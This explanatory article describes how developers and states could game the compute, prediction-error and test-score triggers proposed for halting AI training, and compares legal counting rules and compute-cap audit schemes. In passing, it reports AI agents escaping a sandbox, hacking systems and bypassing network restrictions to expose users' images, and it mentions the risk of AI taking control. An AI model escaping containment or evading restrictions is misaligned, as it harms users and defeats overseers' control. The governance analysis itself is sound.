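# Gaming the indicators that would trigger a halt in AI training

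## Training halts, indirect triggers and what it means to game them

A conditional halt is an agreement to stop training artificial intelligence (AI) models if a stated sign of danger appears. The sign might be the amount of computing power a developer uses on a model, the model's error in predicting text, or its score on a test of dangerous skills. Each of these is a proxy indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that people cannot measure directly, in this case the model's capacity to do great harm. The trigger is the indicator value at which the halt takes effect. Gaming means keeping the indicator below the trigger without giving up the capability it stands for.

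The idea of slowing AI development on agreed terms won prominent backers in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. In November, Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers hold their models to common limits on prediction error. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on this one. Rival plans would cap or audit computing power.

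### Why a halt would rest on indirect signs

A halt could wait until somebody has shown a model to be dangerous, and several pauses in 2026 worked more or less that way. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it. Two weeks later, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) described a partial pause at Anthropic after break-ins by AI agents, programs that let a model act by itself on other computers. OpenAI has also disclosed a pause in September. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, attributed it to a series of incidents. In one, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions, reached public chatbot services and exposed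 users' images.

Each time the incident came before the halt. That order is tolerable when the damage is a leak of images. It would not be tolerable for a model able to cause a catastrophe, and Barnett (2026) explains why in *The Closing Window*. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can then run it. The weights of the top openly available models, the numbers that hold what a model has learned, take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary disk. A government that deleted such a model could not prove to a rival that no copy survived. Restraint is therefore far easier before training than after it, and a trigger has to fire before there is a finished model whose danger anyone could demonstrate.

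Barnett also expects disputes over how much risk the use of a finished, powerful model would carry, and thinks the danger is least apparent in models that can automate AI research, which do no direct harm but could speed the development of successors that do. Tests help only where the testers know what to look for. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a passage in which Pachocki forecasts "further transformative capabilities" as prediction error falls a little more, then admits he doesn't know what they will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

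In theory, an indirect indicator avoids both difficulties because it gives a number early, and rivals who disagree about the danger can still agree on the number. However, the number may not track the danger.

### From chips to a trained model

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Pachocki describes this as training a compressor, since a system that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Developers usually judge success by pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Post-training covers everything after that, mainly reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good results. Kaplan explains that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.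 Pretraining loss does not depend on post-training.

A model's abilities are still not fixed when people start using it. Current "reasoning" models do better when they run for longer on a problem, so using more computing power at this stage can also increase capability. An indicator measured at one stage doesn't capture capability that a developer adds at another.

Computing power, or compute, is the indicator that legislators have chosen so far. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total for a training run is the product of four quantities: the number of chips, the speed of each, the share of that speed the developer really achieves, and the time in seconds. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Suppose the developer gets 40 per cent of that speed out of them and trains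 for 90 days:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The run's total compute is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold in European law and below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California and New York law. The run would cross the European threshold on its 29th day. To reach the American threshold, the developer would have to train for about 290 days in total, or use about 32,000 chips for the same 90 days.

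*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) calls compute "easy to count and hard to fake", which is why legislators favour it. That description fits some of the four factors better than others. Chips leave purchase records and use a lot of electricity, but an outsider would normally have to take the 40 per cent figure from the developer. A developer that reported 30 per cent instead would lower the total to 2.3 × 10^25. A counting rule also determines which chips and which days are included, and much gaming consists of organising training so that the rule counts less of it.

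### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered this problem long before anyone proposed regulating AI. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

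That sentence covers several different failures, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes. In the paper's notation, G is the goal a regulator cares about and M is the measurable proxy for it. In the basic set-up, the regulator picks a cut-off c and permits only states of the world in which M is at least c.

Regressional failure, the simplest kind, happens because M equals G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M partly selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Extremal failure happens when M moves outside the range in which people observed its link with G. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. In causal failure, the regulator's own action breaks the link. For example, a planner who chooses a site for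 its wind speed and then covers it with windmills will change the wind.

In regressional, extremal and causal failures, the proxy drifts away from its target even without an opponent. The adversarial failure involves another agent with its own goals, who knows which metric the regulator uses and acts on that knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who already had their own purposes from agents who act because of the regulator's incentive. They name the second case after the cobra, from a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India. British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

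A halt reverses the inequality, since training may continue only while M stays below c, and this makes the difference between drift and manipulation easy to see. Suppose, as a simplification, that capability is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a given capability takes less compute. In logarithms, G = M + E, where G is capability, M is compute and E is efficiency. A cap on M still lets G rise as far as c + E. If E varied at random between developers, some runs just under the cap would be more capable than the regulator expected and others less. But a developer that wants the most capable model the cap allows will look for the highest E it can find, so the errors will all be in the dangerous direction.

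An indicator can drift far from what it is meant to track without anyone manipulating it. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in early December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 FLOP each, and often far fewer. California's law also counts compute from later rounds of training, so the figure for a single run does not determine a model's legal status. Still, companies want cheaper training anyway, and one could fall below the threshold without considering the law.

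### Three ways to game an indicator

Developers can change the count, change the measurement or change the technology.

Changing the count means doing the same work while having less of it appear in the total. The developer of the 90-day run above could save the model every 22.5 days and record each continuation as a new run. If the rule counts each run separately, the developer would report four totals of about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, all below the European line. A developer can also move work into a category that the rule leaves out, or onto chips that nobody tracks.

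A developer can game an indicator by changing the measured value without changing the model's abilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) remark in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that one could surely build an extremely capable model without using the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities would suggest, so its prediction error would stay above the permitted minimum. On a test of dangerous skills, a developer can get a low score by putting little effort into elicitation, the work of drawing out all that a model can do.

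Changes in technology can make a trigger fail even when the count of operations is complete and honestly reported. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. A new design may also gain capability at a stage the indicator does not cover, as reasoning models do when they run for longer.

A regulator can respond to a changed count by rewriting the counting rule, and to a changed measurement by having someone other than the developer run the test. For new technology, it has to keep lowering the trigger or, as in the regime Barnett describes, restrict the research itself.

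Gaming an indicator doesn't always break a rule. Splitting the 90-day run is lawful avoidance if the rule counts each run separately. It is evasion, like hiding chips or filing false reports, if the rule adds linked runs together and the developer reports them as unrelated. Developing better algorithms is lawful almost everywhere, but could itself be evasion under a regime like the one Barnett describes. Regulators can prevent avoidance by drafting better rules, but they need inspectors and penalties to deal with evasion.

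It also matters who is doing the gaming. A company wants to stay ahead of its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain if neither did. 凤凰网 reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, asked for common standards so that more cautious firms would not lose out. But a company also has auditors, courts and employees who may talk, so it will usually prefer a lawful way around a trigger to a lie.

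A state fears its rivals and has more room to hide. Barnett suggests that governments that foresee a ban might stockpile chips, keep chips in military data centres out of any tracking scheme, or refuse inspectors access to classified research. Evasion by states is hard to police partly because refusal would not prove guilt, since a state with no secret programme may have other reasons to keep foreigners out of its military sites. But few researchers can advance the frontier, and a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme without anybody noticing.

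### Where things stand in December 2026

Three laws already attach consequences to a compute threshold. Rijo gives the lines as follows:

- European Union, AI Act: 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a model above the line has high-impact capabilities, and its developer must notify the authorities within two weeks.
- California, SB 53: 10^26 FLOP. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent.
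- New York, RAISE Act, signed in March 2026: 10^26 FLOP, with the same revenue test.

The three laws require developers to notify, publish and report, but none obliges them to stop training when a run crosses the threshold. So for now, developers who stay below it mostly avoid paperwork and scrutiny. They would have a much stronger reason to stay below a threshold that halted training.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets no trigger for halting training. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside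 auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The monitoring covers capabilities during training, which is close to an indicator, but the accord does not tie the results to a halt. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) found only a vague reference to future laws, and reported that Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the pact just "a start".

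No international agreement in force obliges anyone to halt training when an indicator reaches a stated value. The subject has reached heads of government. In September, Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) placed catastrophic AI risk at the top of the agenda for the upcoming meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. The most concrete proposals come from companies. Altman and Brockman propose a cap that would move as confidence in safety grows, but they don't explain who would enforce it. Pachocki proposes common limits, which still have no first number.

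Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic has stricter terms for a credible slowdown. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had done so. The company argued that a lab that stopped alone would only change who leads.

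## The case for limiting training compute

A lab that stops training will want proof that its rivals have stopped too. Supporters of compute limits argue that outsiders can check computing power more easily than anything else about a model. Heim and Koessler made the standard case in a 2024 paper, quoted in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025). They argue that compute rises with capability and risk, and that it can be quantified early and verified by outsiders. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) develops the argument in a report for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Heim and his coauthors wrote it as outside experts, not on the Commission's behalf.

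### Why supporters favour compute

Developers can estimate a training run's compute before it starts because they have to reserve chips and funding in advance. Erben and colleagues infer that a developer knows one to three weeks before the final pretraining run begins whether the model will cross a threshold. A regulator could then refuse permission for the run before there is a model to copy or test.

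Chips and time gave an estimate of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the run of 10,000 chips over 90 days. A second route needs no information about chips. For many large language models, the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need nearly the same total:

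6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues want developers to report both figures, because a large gap would suggest that one of them is wrong. This partly answers the worry that a developer might understate how hard its chips worked. But in 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and a developer that reported 30 per cent utilisation instead of 40 would create a gap of a factor of only about 1.3. The comparison could expose a large understatement but not one of this size.

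Cloud companies that rent out chips could also use their records to estimate the size of a customer's training run, without learning how the model works. Regulators could investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute, and protect employees who report violations. Erben and colleagues doubt that regulators could verify everything without new laws or international agreements.

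Training on this scale also takes equipment that is hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (a unit that expresses any mix of chips as a number of H100s) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can detect. The supply chain is also narrow. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.

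The most important claim for a halt is that training compute is hard to game. Erben and colleagues argue that a developer who cuts training compute also gives up capability, at least under "the current training paradigm". They cite data on 231 language models in which larger training runs reached lower prediction error. They add that companies have tended to use better algorithms to train larger models instead of using less compute. But they report that the link between compute and capability has weakened. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model into post-training and got a disproportionately large gain in reasoning.

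Because of these doubts, they would use a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, not to mark a fixed level of capability, and they would raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Pistillo and co-authors similarly describe a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" in the law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Errors matter less in a filter than in a halt, because an official can examine a harmless model that the filter catches and let it go, whereas a halt stops the run before anyone has examined the model.

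### What the laws count

The European threshold applies to "cumulative" training compute. According to a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the AI Act), this covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, generating synthetic data (training material that a model produces) and fine-tuning (further training on more specific data). The general rule in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is to count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market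 access*).

The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large pretraining run starts as work on the same model. This prevents the simplest form of splitting, since the four parts of the 90-day run would count as one.

Developers have to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including the samples they reject. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because it may be impossible to tell that data from other public data. On a literal reading, a developer could lower its total by publishing its synthetic data before training on it.

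The Commission also leaves out compute that developers use to evaluate models or to do research that only informs their staff. It also exempts the training of reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and of the "parent" model in distillation, whose outputs another model learns from.

An independent company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A company modifying the 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP model could therefore use about 10^25 FLOP, as much as the European threshold, before the duties applied. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission calls the one-third test indicative, so it could decide a particular case differently.

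The threshold leaves some room for judgement. A developer above it can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, though it bears the burden of proof, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Estimates may also be off by up to 30 per cent, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used 1.15 × 10^25.

The EU AI Act may apply to models that a company keeps in-house. The Act covers models placed on the EU market, but the Commission includes a model used internally if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are out of scope. This matters for a halt because a model that automates AI research could do so without ever being sold.

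California's SB 53 also counts compute from later rounds of training together with compute from the original run. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP as a new model. Unlike the European one-third test, this limit would not have grown with the size of the original model.

### Closing gaps in the count

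Casper and colleagues argue that a developer who wants a low figure will move work into whatever the rule exempts. Their first principle is to count all the money and compute that a developer uses for the technical work of a project. This includes training a stronger model for distillation, as well as training alternative versions that the developer later dropped. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model that V3 had learned from, according to Casper and colleagues.

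Other principles close narrower loopholes. Developers need not count open resources that they get free from others, but they might have to count anything they released themselves in, say, the six months before the project began. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start counting compute from zero. Legal entities in a formal partnership count as one developer, so they cannot split a project to stay under the threshold. Developers would have to justify each estimate and exemption in itemised reports open to audit.

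Casper and colleagues also want separate triggers for cost and compute. A developer can reduce compute by paying people to write training data, or reduce costs by having a model generate it, which takes more compute. A project that stayed under one limit this way might exceed the other. Regular updates to the rules would deal with new techniques.

The remaining two principles could open gaps. One lets developers use reasonable estimates when they cannot get exact figures. The other lets them exclude work that only reduces risks to society, so that the count does not discourage safety measures. Casper and colleagues recognise that a developer might pass off capability work as safety work, and would require an auditable justification for the exemption.

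Erben and colleagues would count less computation. Their rule covers computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, plus computation that produces training material specific to the model's current state. They illustrate the second kind with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation.

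The three approaches differ most over work at the edges of a project:

| Does the total include compute for... | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| private synthetic data? | Yes, with rejected samples | Not if other models could reuse it | Yes |
| training the stronger model in distillation? | No | No | Yes, unless others released it openly |
| abandoned versions and experiments? | Not if they yield only lessons | No | Yes |
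| evaluating the model? | No | No | Yes, unless it serves only to reduce risk |

Counting training compute broadly leaves a developer fewer places to move work outside the count, but it also creates more to argue about. Casper and colleagues admit that nobody can cleanly assign a company's basic research to one model. Erben and colleagues worry about the cost of monitoring and about rules that push developers away from useful techniques just because they use a lot of compute.

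### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

Existing laws use these totals to decide who must report, but in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose using them to limit training. They work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that regards AI far beyond human ability as a likely cause of human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither, and people could keep using existing AI models.

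According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of such plans, the proposal also limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the general limit, and extends monitoring to computing speed, starting at the equivalent of 16 H100s. The lower limit for post-training makes sense because post-training starts from a model that is already capable.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and they think a limit that was too high would do far more harm than one that was too low. Some models near the 2025 frontier were only slightly above the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model, about 5 × 10^24. The cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the limit in less than three days.

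The 16-chip threshold fits the other numbers, though it looks strict. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, six months to reach 10^23 and almost five years to reach 10^24. Breaking the training ban with a cluster too small to attract monitoring would therefore be very slow.

Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models at the FLOP limit more capable by the time any agreement takes effect. Their proposed agreement would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. They believe the full agreement would work if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist.

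Other plans would allow much larger runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare MIRI's numbers with those of three other proposals from 2025: one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

| Proposal | Ban on training compute above | Ban on computing speed above | Licensing or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | – | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100s |
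| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP per second |

Miotti and colleagues would also require a licence for later changes that increase a model's capabilities, whatever compute they take.

The highest ban threshold, 10^27 FLOP, is a thousand times the lowest, 10^24 FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP each. A ban at 10^27 would have allowed all of those training runs, though the larger ones would have needed a licence. A ban at 10^24 would have stopped any of them that used more than that.

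Two of the plans also limit computing speed, as a backup to the limit on total compute. A speed of 10^19 FLOP per second corresponds to about 10,000 H100s, and a cluster at that limit would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^27 FLOP. Under Miotti and colleagues' plan, the speed limit would therefore constrain a single cluster long before the limit on total compute did. The speed limit also applies to equipment, so an inspector could check it without knowing what the chips had been running.

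A low limit reduces the capability a developer can gain by staying just under it, but it makes cheating easier to hide. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of that size would be difficult to conceal. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take only 100 H100s, which would fit in a 12-metre container with cooling units like those on ordinary commercial buildings. A thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, with chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that governments locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory, so that anyone planning a secret run would first have to obtain chips that no government knew about.

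## The case for accounting for all of a company's or country's computing power

Tracking every chip would also make it possible to limit how a company or country uses all of its computing power. A limit on training runs depends on somebody deciding where each run begins and ends, and usually leaves out the experiments from which a developer learns to train better models. If an auditor can account for every chip, a developer gains nothing by dividing or renaming a run.

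Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every plan to slow AI down requires accounting for all of a company's or country's computing power. If regulators required approval for large training runs, or made a company wait before its researchers could use a new model, the company could evade either rule by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Auditors would therefore have to establish that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports, and that the company has no others. Lifland also wants to slow algorithmic research, since delaying only the training runs would create an overhang, a stock of unused improvements that developers could release all at once.

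### Dean and Larsen's plan

A week after Lifland's post, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how a company could do the accounting. All three write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

The company would start by logging every job that runs on its chips and the GPU-hours it uses (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Each entry would record who started the job, the type of chip and the time. Entries for research jobs would also link to their code and datasets, and to any AI agents or further jobs they launched, so that an auditor could trace a chain of automated experiments back to its source. When the company runs a model for customers or staff, the log would include how much text the model processed and whether any of it feeds into training.

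Next, the company would convert its different chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. AI classifiers and people would share the sorting. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running models internally to help with either would all count. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely, but think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't gain much capability from work classed as something else.

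The company would then publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, chip conversion ratios and estimated errors. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had classed as non-capabilities work. Dean and Larsen propose starting with the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then moving the figures to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. Finally, an outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

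The slowdown comes from a cap on the capabilities share. Dean and Larsen's example shows a company before and after it accepts one:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
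| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The top two rows make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent. Most of the freed compute goes to paying customers, which should make the cap easier for a company to bear.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives a rough idea of the effect. In it, progress in algorithms is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work of AI models. If labour stayed the same, cutting research compute from 66 to 20 per cent would slow progress to (20/66)^0.45, or about 58 per cent, of its former speed. But AI labour also runs on chips, which the cap also covers. If labour fell by the same proportion as compute, progress would drop to 30 per cent of its former speed. These figures are illustrations that depend on exponents nobody has measured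 precisely.

In the blog edition of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a tighter cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a burst of progress driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. They think this delay is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and would use the year to put a more durable regime in place. They say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

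A cap set as a share of a company's compute also allows more compute as the company grows. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year (Josh You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). If the company's compute grew at the same rate, a 20 per cent share in about ten months would be as large as a 66 per cent share is today. A lasting halt would need to limit the amount of compute as well as the share.

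Such a cap could apply all the time or only once a trigger fires. IFP, an American think tank, prefers the conditional version. It would set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks, and encourage any company that passed one to move resources into spreading existing capabilities or making the research safer. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described a complete but temporary pause, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute for running models. During such a pause, the published shares would show whether a company had stopped, whichever indicator had triggered the pause.

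A deployment lag, which would make researchers work with older models, is an alternative to a compute cap. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has longer-term benefits. Lifland points out that a lag requires the same accounting, since an auditor must know that no internal job is running a restricted model.

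### Anthropic's published figures

Anthropic disclosed part of its own compute allocation two months before Dean and Larsen's plan. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, along with the share of research that AI does and the oversight of AI agents. Anthropic's reason, as reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and could become a critical means of slowing it.

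EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that from 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic spent on AI research and development, and research driven by AI took about 12 per cent. Dean and Larsen's unpaced company spends a similar share of its research on non-capabilities work, about 6 per cent (4 of 68 points).

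Anthropic's percentages are shares of research compute only, so they don't show how much of the company's total compute goes to capabilities. Its IPO filing helps a little. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it for research, with less than a third estimated to serve customers. That is consistent with the example, in which serving customers takes 21 per cent of compute. The comparison is rough, though, because the filing covers six months of spending and the September post covers a week of compute use.

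According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic noted that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute does not measure the effort behind it. This also matters for the cap, because under pacing, non-capabilities research in Dean and Larsen's example rises from 4 to 11 per cent of compute and from 6 to 37 per cent of research compute. If safety researchers can't use that much, a company will look for other work to classify as non-capabilities research.

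### Ways to relabel research

Once every chip is in the log, a company that wants to exceed its cap has to describe the work falsely or move it elsewhere. Dean and Larsen list seven types of attack on their scheme. In their diagram, five occur when jobs enter the database, where a company could omit jobs or record false details. The other two, misclassifying research and using outside compute, occur later, between the database and the published figures. Dean and Larsen are most worried about these two, partly because neither requires an explicit lie. A manager under pressure can repeatedly decide, in good faith, that a doubtful project is permitted.

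A company could train on its customers' conversations, or have its own model do research through an ordinary customer account and then bring the results back inside, as Lifland warns. The log marks traffic that feeds into training, which then counts as capabilities work. Research done through a customer account is harder to see. Some customers buy a service under which the company keeps no record of their text, and for that traffic the log would show the account and the volume but no transcript.

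Casper and colleagues had already warned that developers might present capabilities work as safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that holds even if companies reframe their projects to get around it. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work, and they ignore activities that use little compute. They note that the safest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they reject it because it would remove the compute that companies could spend on safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information. If the line proved too hard to enforce, they would stop exempting narrow safety work, narrow product development or both.

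Work that advances both safety and capability also weakens the economic case for promising safety a fixed share of compute. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model of a laboratory dividing its compute and finds that a company loses little by committing to a constant share before anyone knows which safety methods will work, unless safety work also advances capability.

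Idle chips, such as spares, chips under repair and new racks, have no jobs to log, so the company has to estimate their share of the total. In the example it is 7 per cent. A company that ran capabilities research on chips it reported as idle could publish a capabilities share of 20 per cent when the true share was 27 per cent. Measuring electricity use would help detect this, because a busy chip draws far more power than an idle one.

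A company could move work off its own chips by renting chips through another firm or using a rival's model for its own research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so there is plenty of compute elsewhere. Dean and Larsen propose that each company state in its report that it isn't moving capabilities work outside or misclassifying it. A company doing either would then be making a false claim instead of staying silent, and would face whatever liability the reporting channel carries.

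A company can also lower its capabilities share without changing its research, by counting more computing power in its total. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether that capacity belongs to the developer, which may be unable to switch it to research. Anthropic pays for the capacity, while OpenAI did not before 2026. If the company in the example added partner capacity equal to 32 per cent of its old total, its capabilities share would fall from 66 per cent to 50 (66/132), though its researchers would have as many chips as before. Inaccurate conversion ratios can also lower the share. Rating the research chips a fifth too low would reduce it from 66 per cent to about 61.

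### How much error an audit would leave

The random sample of non-capabilities projects is the easiest check to assess, because its strength can be calculated. The company would draw projects in proportion to their compute. If a disguised project used a tenth of the non-capabilities compute, its chance of appearing in 30 independent draws would be 1 − 0.9^30, or 96 per cent. A project that used 2 per cent would have a 45 per cent chance of appearing in one report and a 91 per cent chance of appearing at least once over four reports. But a disguised project that was drawn would be caught only if a reader recognised it. The company writes the project descriptions, so an auditor would have to compare them with the code and datasets in the log.

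Companies would also have to sort far more jobs than people can read. Anthropic has already tried automated sorting for another measurement. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic drew up about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records, had its model Claude study how much of each task AI did, and used a separate instance of Claude to grade the result. This shows that automated sorting is practical on a fairly large scale, but not how the grader would perform if the people describing the tasks wanted to mislead it.

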